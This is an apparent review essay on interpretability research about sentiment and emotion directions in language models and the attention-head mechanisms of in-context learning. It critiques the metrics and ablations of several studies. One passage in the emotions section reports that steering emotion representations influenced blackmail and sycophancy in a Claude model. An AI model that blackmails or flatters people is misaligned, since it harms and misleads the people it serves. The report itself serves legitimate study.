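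The summaries became more important when the preference was further from the question. In another version of the stories, each preference ended in a full stop, and irrelevant text such as "He has a red hat and wears it everywhere" followed it. Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them:

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
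|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 extra tokens, the full stops had 15% more effect than the phrases. The ratio between the two effects would rise if the full stops' effect grew or the phrases' effect shrank, so it shows only a change in their relative importance. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may matter even more in long texts, but 22 tokens is about one sentence, too short a distance to show this.

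### How much of the sentiment is at commas

The paper's best-known figures come from the ablations on SST reviews with a comma, where removing the sentiment direction everywhere cut Pythia-2.8b's accuracy from 100% to 62%. One can express such a loss in percentage points or as a share of the 50 points above chance:

| What they removed | Accuracy | Loss in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Fall in score difference |
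|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 38 | 76% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18 | 36% | 18% |
| Entire hidden state at commas, replaced by the average comma | 81% | 19 | 38% | 17% |

The abstract reports the 76% and describes the 36% as "nearly half" of it. Both are shares of the above-chance accuracy, and their ratio is 47%. Measured by the score difference, however, removing the direction at the commas has only a quarter of the effect of removing it everywhere (18/71). Removing it at the commas probably lowers accuracy so much because many reviews were close to the boundary, where a small change in score reverses the answer.

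Replacing the entire hidden state at each comma reduced performance barely more than removing only the sentiment direction there. So almost everything at the commas that mattered for this task seems to lie along that one direction. This is stronger evidence that the commas store a summary of sentiment than the size of the drop in performance is.

The 76% share also depends on chance accuracy. The model's answer counted as correct only if the right label word scored higher than the other and was among the ten most likely next tokens. If Tigges and colleagues also applied this rule after the ablation, an answer could count as wrong even when the model still favoured the right label word, because both words had dropped out of the top ten. Chance accuracy could then be below 50%.

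DeepSeek and Gemma models seem to rely less on punctuation than GPT-2 does. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested question answering by setting hidden states to zero. Punctuation was both sufficient and necessary in layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, where performance stayed high when almost only the hidden states at full stops and question marks were kept, and collapsed when only those were set to zero. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient only in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. The sufficiency results are more convincing than the necessity results, because setting a hidden state to zero can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the missing information.

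These differences fit the work on truth. Marks and Tegmark found truth information at the full stop in LLaMA-2-13B, but the pattern was less regular in the 70B model. Models therefore commonly store information about a sentence at its final punctuation, but a probe that reads only the full stop may miss it in models that store it elsewhere.

### Positive and negative as separate directions

A single sentiment axis runs from negative through neutral to positive. A model might instead have one direction for positive content and another for negative content. Tigges and colleagues argue that the two descriptions are equivalent, because they also found a direction that separates emotionally charged words from neutral ones. If $x$ is that direction and $y$ is the sentiment direction, positive and negative content have the directions

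$$p = x + y, \qquad n = x - y,$$

and one can recover the original pair as $x = (p+n)/2$ and $y = (p-n)/2$. Both pairs span the same plane, so geometry alone can't determine which pair the model "really" uses. Evidence that the model processes positive and negative content in different places would be more informative.

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tests which layers carry sentiment that affects the output of three small models, Llama-3.2-1B and the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5. The prompts came in sets of three, such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the same sentence with "rejected", and a neutral one about receiving an email. Venkatesh copied hidden states from the good-news or bad-news prompt into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on a score: the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" minus that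 of words such as "okay" and "sorry". The effect typically peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news.

Venkatesh concludes that positive and negative sentiment are distinct processes rather than two ends of one axis. The patching results support this only weakly, because they depend on which token positions are patched, and Venkatesh's written procedure doesn't specify them. Copying a whole layer at every position should have the same effect at every layer when the prompts are equally long, for the same reason it gives exactly 100% in Tigges and colleagues' experiment. Copying a single position should work in early layers at "rejected" and in late layers at the last token, because attention moves the information from one to the other.

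Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in score, which is also a problem because bad news should lower the score. If the maximum takes the sign into account, the peak is a layer where the bad news had little effect or even raised the score.

The steering results in the same paper fit a single axis better than separate good-news and bad-news directions. Adding the good-news direction to 50 neutral prompts made the score more positive in 92% to 100% of cases, and subtracting it made the score more negative in 70% to 84%. The separate bad-news direction had a weak effect in the Qwen models and the opposite of the intended effect in Llama.

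### Tone and audience

The change from a complaint to praise may differ between a formal letter and a message to a friend, even if positive and negative are two ends of one axis. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, using 221 invented events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. GPT-4o described each event with a good and a bad outcome in four tones and for four audiences, which gave 3,536 texts. For each pair, Du and colleagues subtracted the negative text's hidden state from the positive text's, in a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model. The shared sentiment direction is the average of these differences across the training events.

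On new events, the average difference for the tones or the audiences had a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with the shared direction. But for an individual pair, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Removing it left 83% to 91% of the length. (The two ranges agree, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.17} \approx 0.91$ and $\sqrt{1 - 0.30} \approx 0.84$.)

The high cosines are a result of averaging. In Llama, the shared part of a typical difference is 0.43 times its total length and the rest 0.90 times. If the rest varied randomly between the 33 test events, averaging over them would shrink it by a factor of $\sqrt{33}$, to 0.16. The cosine would then be

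$$\frac{0.43}{\sqrt{0.43^2 + 0.16^2}} \approx 0.94.$$

Individual pairs may therefore differ mostly in other directions, even when the cosine between the averages is this high. The same caution applies to any sentiment direction computed by averaging over many texts.

Some of what remains depends systematically on tone and audience. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could identify a pair's tone or audience on new events more accurately than with shuffled labels. Two dimensions captured at least 90% of the variation between the average remainders of the four tones, and the same was true of the four audiences. But much of an individual pair's remainder may reflect the event and the words that describe its outcome, so the 83% to 91% is an upper limit on how much depends on usage.

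Du and colleagues also steered Llama towards a different tone. GPT-4o judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone than a control in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the steered sentences kept the requested good or bad outcome, so tone can change while sentiment stays the same. The experiment doesn't show that the usage-dependent part of *sentiment* affects the output, because Du and colleagues computed the steering vector by averaging each tone's hidden states over the positive and negative versions. This averaging cancels out any difference between how a tone expresses praise and complaint.

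### Emotions

Fear and sadness are both negative, so a sentiment axis can't fully distinguish them. Psychologists often add a second dimension, *arousal*, which runs from calm to excited. Neutral states tend to have lower arousal than strongly positive or negative ones, so a plot of emotions with sentiment on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical axis is roughly V-shaped.

Choi and Weber (2026) looked for this shape in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked the models to name the emotion in Reddit comments that people had labelled, and kept the hidden states for the comments the models got right. They then trained a linear probe for every pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as a distance, so emotions that are easier to tell apart are farther apart.

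The resulting maps had neutral near the point of the V and positive and negative emotions along its two arms. They matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. A larger model, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, gave a similar layout, with a significant match in 34 of its 80 layers.

The models named the right emotion for only 14% to 21% of the comments, and Choi and Weber built the maps from those comments. They also read the hidden states when the model was about to name an emotion from a list in the prompt, so the maps may partly reflect the meanings of the emotion words and not only the feelings expressed in the comments.

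The V shape means the path from negative to positive emotions bends. In one dimension, a method that follows the bend represented the emotions more faithfully than a straight projection did, but in two or more dimensions its advantage was small. Choi and Weber conclude that the space is only mildly curved and that linear methods remain a good approximation.

They found no small, fixed number of dimensions. By a common measure of how widely variance is spread, the 20 emotions in Gemma occupied about 17 dimensions. This is probably due in part to using probe accuracy as the distance between emotions. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and Gemma's probes averaged over 90% in every layer, so most pairs of emotions were almost equally far apart. Twenty points at exactly equal distances need 19 dimensions, regardless of the model's own geometry.

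Choi and Weber describe two other 2026 studies in which emotion directions affected models' behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are organised by valence and arousal, and that steering with them influences behaviours such as blackmail and sycophancy. Sun and colleagues steered models within a plane of valence and arousal, which changed how often the models refused requests.

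Studies disagree about which layers represent emotions best. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) probed Llama models layer by layer and found that positive and negative sentiment was clearest in the middle layers, as in GPT-2 and Pythia, but specific emotions were clearest in the first layers. But in Gemma and Mistral, Choi and Weber's probes generally improved towards the middle layers. The studies used different models, datasets and tasks, any of which could explain the disagreement. For example, a model that has to choose an emotion from a list may need more layers to prepare its answer.

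Di Palma and colleagues also found that their sentiment probes were more accurate when given the maximum, minimum and mean of each coordinate over all the tokens in a text than when given only the last token. We would expect this if sentiment is spread over adjectives, nouns and commas, but the probes may also have improved because the combined vector has three times as many numbers.

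## Separation by label and alignment with label words in in-context learning

A model can have a clear sentiment direction in its middle layers and still fail to output "positive" after a favourable review. To explain such failures, Yang and colleagues define separability and alignment precisely.

They start with $n$ texts that each have one of two labels, A or B, and write $h_i$ for the hidden state at the final colon of text $i$. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the separability along $u$ is the share of states on the correct side of a boundary that passes through the origin at right angles to $u$:

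$$S(u) = \frac{1}{n}\Big( \#\{i \in A : u \cdot h_i \geq 0\} + \#\{i \in B : u \cdot h_i < 0\} \Big).$$

The *maximum separability* $S^*$ is the largest value of $S(u)$ over all directions. Rotating $u$ slightly usually moves no state across the boundary, so many neighbouring directions can reach the same maximum.

Alignment also has two parts. *Output alignment* requires one of the two label words to outscore every other token in the vocabulary. *Directional alignment* requires a direction of maximum separability, $u^*$, to be parallel to the label-difference direction $d = E_A - E_B$, where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the label words' unembedding vectors.

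### Why accuracy cannot exceed separability

Suppose the model gives the correct answer for a text with label A. Then A's label word has the highest score of all tokens, so it scores at least as high as B's, which means that $d \cdot h \geq 0$. For a correct answer on a text with label B, $d \cdot h < 0$, if ties count as A. Every correctly answered text is therefore on the correct side of the boundary perpendicular to $d$, and

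$$\text{accuracy} \leq S\!\left(\frac{d}{\|d\|}\right) \leq S^*.$$

The first two quantities are equal if a label word always has the top score. The last two are equal if $d$ is a direction that reaches the maximum. (The published proof has the inequality reversed at the step from two label words to the full vocabulary, but the theorem is correct.) With more than two equally common labels, accuracy cannot exceed the average of $S^*$ over all pairs of labels.

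The bound is not very informative when there are few texts and many dimensions. If there are fewer texts than dimensions and no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, some direction separates the states perfectly even if the labels are random, so $S^*$ is 100%. Yang and colleagues tested at most 1,000 texts per dataset, and the hidden states of all their models have more than 1,000 dimensions, so the bound probably never limited the accuracies they measured.

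In practice, they can't search every direction, so they train a logistic classifier on half of the states and report its accuracy on the other half as the *separability score*. Testing on new texts also prevents random labels from looking separable. The score is not exactly the quantity in the theorem, because the classifier's default settings also allow a boundary that doesn't pass through the origin.

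### Four hidden states

Suppose the label-difference direction is $(1, 0)$. Class A has hidden states $(0.2, 1)$ and $(-0.2, 1)$, and class B has $(0.2, -1)$ and $(-0.2, -1)$. The second coordinate separates the classes perfectly. The choice between the label words depends only on the first coordinate, which is positive for one state in each class, so accuracy is 50%.

If a later layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, the states become $(0.7, 1)$ and $(0.3, 1)$ for A and $(-0.3, -1)$ and $(-0.7, -1)$ for B, and all four answers are correct. If another layer then adds 0.6 to every first coordinate, the values become 1.3 and 0.9 for A and 0.3 and −0.1 for B. The B state at 0.3 is now on the wrong side of zero, so accuracy falls to 75%. This constant shift is a *label bias*, which makes one label word more probable regardless of the input text.

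| Hidden states | Maximum separability | Share of variance along $d$ | Gap between class means along $d$, in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 4% | 0 | 50% |
| Half of second coordinate added to first | 100% | 22% | 5 | 100% |
| Then 0.6 added to first | 100% | 22% | 5 | 75% |

Yang and colleagues' measures of directional alignment include the share of variance, the gap between the means, and the product of the two. A constant shift changes neither the variance nor the difference between the means, so these measures stay the same in the last row and can't detect label bias.

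Their other measure, *singular alignment*, is the larger of the cosines between $d$ and the two directions along which the states vary most. A correct answer does not require a high cosine. In the second row, the class means differ by $(1, 2)$, which has a cosine of only 0.45 with $d$, but the accuracy is 100%. The theorem's condition that $d$ be parallel to a chosen $u^*$ is sufficient but not necessary, because $d$ only has to be one of the many directions that separate the classes.

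Another advantage of the gap between the means is that it depends only on dot products between unembedding vectors and hidden states, so it stays the same under any change of coordinates that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The other measures can change, which is the problem Yao and colleagues raised about cosines in general.

### Separability first, alignment later

Yang and colleagues applied these measures at every layer of seven Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks in three of their six datasets are to classify film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), sentences as subjective or objective, and questions by type. The task in the other three is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, with "true", "false" and sometimes "maybe" as the label words. Each prompt contained either no examples or eight randomly chosen ones.

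Separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off, whether or not the prompt included examples. Directional alignment stayed low in the early layers and rose sharply once separability had levelled off, but mainly in prompts with examples. The number of dimensions over which the states were spread kept rising in prompts without examples, but in prompts with examples it rose and then fell as the states became more concentrated along a few directions.

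LLaMA-2-70B's average accuracy over the six datasets rose from 0.24% with no examples to 80.57% with eight. Separability scores were close in the two conditions, so Yang and colleagues conclude that examples help mainly by improving alignment.

Going from 4 to 24 examples also left separability almost unchanged while alignment and accuracy improved. The same was true when the examples were chosen for their similarity to each text instead of at random. These results support the paper's conclusion, but only if one relies on the directional measures. The paper measures output alignment as logit-lens accuracy, which at the last layer is the model's accuracy by definition, so the agreement between the two there is not evidence.

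The change comes at different depths for different tasks. Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding to the main directions of variation in LLaMA-2-70B, which has 80 layers, to find the tokens most associated with them. For film reviews, "negative" appeared among the tokens at layer 21 but not at layer 20. For subjective and objective sentences, "objective" first appeared at layer 52. A curve averaged over six datasets therefore hides the gap of more than thirty layers between these transitions.

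### When symbols replace the labels

In the most informative variation, Yang and colleagues replaced the label words in the examples with arbitrary symbols, so a negative review was labeled "@" and a positive one "#". The review text was the same, but the correct answers had different unembedding vectors. Accuracy fell, and the late rise in alignment was much flatter.

The tokens decoded from the main directions suggest what happened in between. In LLaMA-2-70B, "positive" appeared at layer 25, but "@" only at layer 41 and "#" at layer 42. The ordinary words remained, with "positive" still decoded at layer 80. In one task about whether one sentence follows from another, "False" appeared at layer 24 and the symbols at layer 45.

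The hidden states thus seem to vary first along directions tied to the ordinary class names, and only later along directions that favour the symbols. Competition between these directions could explain part of the lost accuracy. The exact layers are uncertain because the lists contain only ten tokens per layer, and many of them, such as "Armen" and "embargo", are unrelated to the task.

### A replication and a different measure of separability

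Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, repeated the layer-by-layer analysis on Llama-3-8B with film reviews, question types and news topics. The accuracy of a linear probe peaked in the early to middle layers, and alignment increased only in the final layers. The original study had already included this model and the first two datasets, so the replication extends the result only to news topics.

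The replication also measures alignment differently, as the cosine between a hidden state and the unembedding vector of the correct label word. This cosine can rise even if the hidden state aligns equally well with the other label word. For example, if the label words have the unembedding vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, the hidden state $(0, 5)$ has a cosine of 0.71 with both. The replication is therefore better evidence for the order of the two stages than for the claim that the states come to differ along the label-difference direction.

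Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar distinction with different tools in *The Geometry of Prompting*. They separate the quality of a representation from its *readout alignment*, which is how well the unembedding uses it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, mainly on generated sentences that each expressed joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise.

They measured separability by *manifold capacity*. The procedure projects the hidden states onto random spaces with progressively fewer dimensions and estimates the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear boundary can usually separate one class from the rest. Capacity is the number of classes divided by that number of dimensions. For five emotions, the capacity is 0.1 if 50 dimensions are needed and 0.2 if 25 are needed.

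With five examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on the examples. Capacity at the final layer hardly changed, and even in the worst runs it was higher than with an instruction that listed the categories without examples. When the labels were consistently swapped, so that joyful sentences had the label "Anger", accuracy was low whether scored against the swapped or the original labels, but capacity was about as high as with the correct labels. In the worst runs and with swapped labels, the model separated the emotions but failed to turn that separation into the required word.

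Unlike Yang and colleagues, Kirsanov and colleagues found that examples improve separability, raising capacity at the last token well above the level reached with an instruction alone. The two results are compatible because a probe's accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If two classes lie at 1 and −1 on some axis, a probe gets 100% whether the spread around each is 0.1 or 0.9, but the tighter clusters stay separable when projected to fewer dimensions. Examples may therefore make the classes more compact even when a linear probe's accuracy has little room to improve.

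The studies also disagree about arbitrary labels. Replacing the names of the emotions with letters greatly reduced capacity at the last token. Poor alignment may therefore not be the only reason that uninformative labels reduce accuracy. The hidden states averaged over the tokens of the sentence itself had about the same capacity with correct, swapped and letter labels, so the choice of label words seems to matter mostly when the model gathers the information at the last token.

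### When the model names no label

The 0.24% accuracy without examples is too low to be explained by an inability to tell the classes apart. Each dataset has two to six labels, so choosing a label word at random would give an average accuracy of about 39%. The model almost certainly gave the highest score to a token that was not a label word nearly every time.

Yang and colleagues score accuracy over the entire vocabulary, so any token other than the correct label word counts as a failure of alignment, even "good" after a favourable review. Their prompt for film reviews is the review followed by "Sentiment:", which doesn't indicate that the answer should be "positive" or "negative".

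In the example with four states, the effect can reduce accuracy from 100% to 0%. This happens in the version with 100% accuracy if the label words have the unembedding vectors $(0.5, 0, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0, 0)$, every hidden state has a third coordinate of 1, and a line break has the unembedding vector $(0, 0, 1)$. The line break then always scores 1, while the label words never score more than 0.35. The right label word still scores higher than the wrong one in every case.

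Low output alignment can therefore mean that the model ranks highest either the wrong label word or a token that is not a label word. Reporting accuracy over the label words alone as well as over the full vocabulary would distinguish the two cases. Kirsanov and colleagues also score the full vocabulary. Choosing randomly among their five emotion labels would give 20% accuracy, so their runs below 10% probably include many answers that named no emotion.

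Choraria and colleagues provide evidence that much of the zero-shot failure on film reviews is of this second kind. They computed the average difference between the hidden states with and without examples, $\bar{c}$, and added a multiple of it to each zero-shot state $q_i$. The score of token $v$ was then

$$E_v \cdot q_i + \lambda\, E_v \cdot \bar{c}.$$

The best combination of layers and $\lambda$ was about 86% accurate on SST-2, compared with about 95% for the model with real examples. The second term is the same for every review. It can raise both label words above the other tokens and remove a bias towards one of them, but it can't change how the reviews differ from one another. So for at least 86% of the reviews, $d \cdot q_i$ was already on the correct side of some threshold without any examples.

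At least for sentiment in Llama-3-8B, this conflicts with the view that zero-shot states differ in a direction unrelated to the label words. In terms of the example, the model may mostly need to add a constant shift rather than mix the coordinates. However, the 86% is the best result from a search over many settings, and the same method did noticeably worse on news topics and question types, which have more labels.

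A follow-up paper, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025), draws a similar distinction. It divides alignment into two steps. The first moves the hidden state towards the subspace spanned by the label words' unembedding vectors, and the second rotates it within that subspace towards the correct word. The paper attributes weak zero-shot performance to the first step. The two steps depend on different attention heads.

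Scoring over the full vocabulary also affects results on prompts with examples. Yang and colleagues asked for the professions of famous people, using four examples in each prompt. In one condition, none of the examples had the correct profession. LLaMA-2-70B scored 57.78% in that condition and 78.89% when at least one did. Part of the difference could come from marking answers such as "musician" wrong when the expected word was "singer".

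Part of the result does not depend on the scoring rule, because the directional measures ignore every token except the label words and they also rise more with examples. But the 80-point gain in accuracy reflects both learning which words to use and learning which class each word names, so it doesn't measure the size of a change in direction.

### The concept direction and the label-difference direction

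Hidden states can separate by truth or sentiment, but no fixed concept direction can point towards the right answer in every prompt, because the label words depend on the prompt. If the examples swap "positive" and "negative", the label-difference direction reverses.

In the four-state example, the second coordinate can stand for sentiment. The model had to add half of it to the first coordinate with the original labels, and has to subtract half with swapped labels. The class means then differ by $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$, respectively, and both differences have a cosine of 0.89 with the sentiment direction. Nearly the same separation can therefore lead to opposite answers. The low accuracy that Kirsanov and colleagues found with swapped emotion labels suggests that their models had trouble making this kind of change.

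A prompt can also change which concept separates a model's hidden states. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave Llama3-8B-Instruct 1,920 short stories with a question about either their topic or their emotion. The states formed clearer groups by emotion when the question was about emotion. A sentiment direction fitted to one kind of prompt may therefore explain less of the variation under another.

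They also looked for the simplest map that turns the states from one prompt into those from the other, and tested each map by inserting its output at one layer. Across six language and vision-language models, a constant shift moved the answers closer to those expected under the second prompt. Maps that can mix coordinates, as in the step that adds half of one coordinate to another, improved the answers further, and only these maps came close to reproducing the second prompt's grouping of the inputs. A rotation with uniform scaling did not reproduce it. These prompts contained instructions and no examples, but the result suggests that changing the task involves both kinds of change in the toy example.

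The interventions by Marks and Tegmark are causal evidence that later layers connect a concept to the label words. They added the truth direction in earlier layers and at tokens before the answer, so it did not have to be parallel to the difference between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Later layers could have converted the truth direction into that difference.

A more direct test would measure the angle between a truth or sentiment direction, fitted on prompts without examples, and the direction that separates the classes at the final colon of an in-context prompt. A search found no such measurement. The closest comes from Jayabahu, who used the game where a model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. He compared a probe fitted only to ally trials with a probe for the flag's actual value, fitted to both ally and rival trials. When the prompt stated the value, the cosines between the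 two probes in three models were mostly between 0.93 and 0.99 in shallow layers and between 0.40 and 0.59 in deep ones.

One would expect this pattern if the ally-trained probe follows the truth early on and the prescribed answer later. But both probes are for the same label in a game without worked examples, and neither is a label-difference direction. Jayabahu warns against treating the cosine as a measure of how much the two labels are confused.

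To study in-context learning, one could fit a sentiment direction to the hidden states of zero-shot reviews, then record the states of the same reviews after examples with ordinary, swapped and symbolic labels. At each layer, one would compare the difference in class means with the sentiment direction and with the label-difference direction for the labels in the prompt. The difference in means is better than $u^*$ for this comparison because many directions can separate the same states equally well. Cosines with an unembedding vector would still depend on the coordinates unless one fixed an inner product, such as the causal one. The gap between the means along the label-difference direction would not depend on the coordinates. If the framework is right and the model follows the swapped labels, the gap along the label-difference direction for the prompt's labels should stay positive in the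 later layers. The gap along the fixed direction "positive" minus "negative" should therefore change sign in those layers, while the gap along the sentiment direction should keep its sign in the earlier layers.

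## How attention heads and task vectors produce the alignment

The earlier example prompt was "A dull, lifeless plot. Sentiment: negative. I laughed all the way through. Sentiment: positive. I like this movie. Sentiment:". To answer correctly at the last colon, the model needs the label words, the sentiment each one stands for, and the sentiment of the new review.

### From the examples to the last colon

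An attention head compares a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each earlier position. The larger their dot product, the more attention that earlier position gets. The head then sums the *value* vectors from those positions, weighted by attention, and writes the result to the current position.

A *previous-token head* attends mainly to the token just before the current one. At "negative" and "positive", that token is a colon, and the head copies information from it that marks each label as following a colon. An *induction head* at the last colon has a query that matches this mark, so it attends to both labels and copies information from them.

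Attending to words that follow a colon brings both label words to the last colon, so it doesn't determine which label is right. Suppose the two label words have perpendicular unembedding vectors of length 1 and the head copies those vectors. If it puts 0.4 of its attention on each word, it raises both scores by 0.4. If it puts 0.6 on "positive" and 0.2 on "negative", it raises the score of "positive" by 0.4 more than that of "negative". To attend more to "positive", the head needs a key there that reflects the sentiment of "I laughed all the way through" and a query at the last colon that reflects the sentiment of "I like this movie".

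*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) proposed that label words gather information about their examples in shallow layers, and that deep layers extract it to make the prediction. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar three-step process in which the model encodes each text, merges each example's encoding with its label token, and copies label information from the examples that resemble the new text. Disabling these steps seriously damaged performance, though the paper also found other parallel mechanisms.

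Gao and Gao (2026) tested what information the label tokens hold in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave short sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" and "bar", to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. They measured the *margin*, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 1 means the correct label is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

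One experiment in Qwen3-4B exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. Copying only the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 from the exchanged prompt into the original reproduced 86% of the effect of the exchange. A second experiment kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, which lowered the margin by 2.87. The key vectors at the label tokens in the same layers accounted for 2.35 of this drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect.

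A label token therefore holds both the label's identity, which heads can copy, and the class of its example, which heads can match on. About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 of 36 write the class there, so this happens in the middle of this model rather than in its shallow layers. About ninety later heads attend from the end of the prompt to the labels with the matching class. Gao and Gao describe them as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token.

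### Removing heads

Yang and colleagues gave each head two scores. One was its attention from each token to the token before, and the other was its attention from the last colon to the examples' label tokens. They treated the top 10% on the first score as previous-token heads and the top 10% on the second as induction heads, then set the outputs of one group at a time to zero. These are the average accuracies over six datasets with eight examples:

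| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
| Gemma-7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |
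| Gemma-2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |

In LLaMA-2-70B, removing the previous-token heads lowered separability and reduced the gap between the class means along the label-difference direction, but had little effect on the other directional measures. Removing the induction heads lowered every measure of alignment but left separability largely intact.

The model probably scored only 2.50% because it stopped naming labels in most of its answers. Like the 0.24% without examples, this accuracy is too far below the 39% expected from random labels to come from confusing the classes. If the model picked at random whenever it named a label, it would score about 2.50% by naming one in about 6% of its answers, since 0.06 × 39% is about 2.3%. It could also score this low by nearly always naming the wrong label, but that is far less likely, because it would have to tell the classes apart and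 then reverse them.

Without previous-token heads, all seven models also score below 39%. A model that had only lost the ability to distinguish the classes would still output a label and score near chance. Uneven class sizes might explain a score slightly below chance, but hardly the 10.59% in LLaMA-2-7B. Removing these heads probably also makes the models output labels less often, so the roles of the two head types are less distinct than "previous-token heads separate, induction heads align" suggests.

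In the three largest models, removing random heads causes a drop of at most about 3 percentage points, which supports a specific role for the two groups of heads. In the four smallest, it causes a drop of 27 to 38 points, so some of the damage there comes from removing a tenth of the heads, regardless of which ones. Removing the induction heads still does far more damage.

Yang and colleagues also removed the same groups of heads from LLaMA-2-70B on zero-shot prompts. Removing the induction heads had practically no effect on separability or alignment, as expected, since these prompts contain no labels to copy. Removing the previous-token heads still lowered both. Those heads seem to be part of how the model reads any text, not just prompts with examples, probably by combining neighbouring words.

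The selection criterion for induction heads limits the conclusion because it includes any head that attends strongly to the label tokens, whether that head attends to tokens after a colon or to labels whose reviews match the new one. The ablation shows that the model has to attend from the last colon to the labels. It doesn't show how much of the loss comes from removing access to the label words and how much from removing information about which label fits.

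### Naming a label and choosing the right one

In a follow-up paper, Yang and colleagues try to separate these two contributions by scoring every attention head on task recognition and task learning. *Task recognition* means identifying the set of possible labels, and *task learning* means identifying which texts go with which label. The distinction comes from earlier work by Pan and colleagues, who altered the labels in prompts.

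A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output $a$ that lies in the space spanned by the label words' unembedding vectors. With two labels, its learning score is

$$\frac{a \cdot (E_{\text{correct}} - E_{\text{wrong}})}{\text{recognition score}}.$$

On average over seven datasets, mainly in Llama-3-8B, removing the top 3% of heads by recognition score reduced the share of answers that named any label from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% by learning score reduced that share by only about 10 points but lowered accuracy by about 30 points. The recognition heads attended more to the examples' labels, while the learning heads attended more to the new text.

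Induction heads mostly resembled recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning, where randomly chosen heads would rank. Removing induction heads also had much the same effect as removing recognition heads.

However, the learning score may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of head, because it divides by the recognition score. Suppose the label words have perpendicular unembedding vectors of length 1 and "positive" is correct. A head that adds 3 times the vector for "positive" and 2 times the vector for "negative" widens the gap by 1, but its learning score is only 0.28. A head that adds 0.1 times the first vector and subtracts 0.1 times the second widens the gap by only 0.2, but gets the highest possible score, 1.41. An induction head that copies both labels but gives the correct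 one more weight would therefore rank low for learning, even if it contributed a lot to the choice. The class-matching heads that Gao and Gao found may well be like this.

The ablations don't have this problem, since they measure the effect on the model's answers. They are good evidence that a model can lose much of its ability to choose the correct label while still outputting labels. They are weaker evidence that induction heads contribute little to that choice, because when a model outputs no label, we can't tell whether it would have chosen correctly.

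### Task vectors

If the model uses the examples mainly to determine which words to output, a single vector might replace them. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) argues that the model often behaves as if it compressed the examples into one vector, then applied it to the new input.

Their method replaces the hidden state at the last token of a zero-shot prompt with the hidden state at the same point in a prompt with examples. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) implements this by using 100 prompts with 60 examples each to obtain a vector for every layer. It then tests each layer's vector on 100 new inputs and uses the accuracies to select a layer. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a variant that averages the hidden states at the arrow between input and output over many prompts, and adds the average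 instead of substituting it.

Substitution erases any information about the new input that the last token's hidden state held at that layer. If the model still answers correctly, later layers must get that information from earlier tokens, so the task and the input can reach the last token separately. Choraria and colleagues build the same order into their theory, in which the context first narrows the set of possible answers and the input then selects one.

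In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) build a function vector from the outputs of a small number of attention heads that carry information about the task. Adding this vector in the middle layers had strong effects, even in zero-shot prompts and ordinary text unlike the original examples. Information about the possible outputs was not enough to reconstruct the vector, so at least on the tasks they tested, it contains more than a list of candidate answers.

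Yang and colleagues applied this method to classification. For each induction head in LLaMA-2-70B, they averaged the output at the last token over 50 prompts with eight examples each, then summed the averages across heads. Adding this sum at layer 30 of 80 substantially raised zero-shot accuracy on held-out texts. In the follow-up, the vector from recognition heads raised zero-shot accuracy to about the level reached with examples, while the vector from learning heads helped less.

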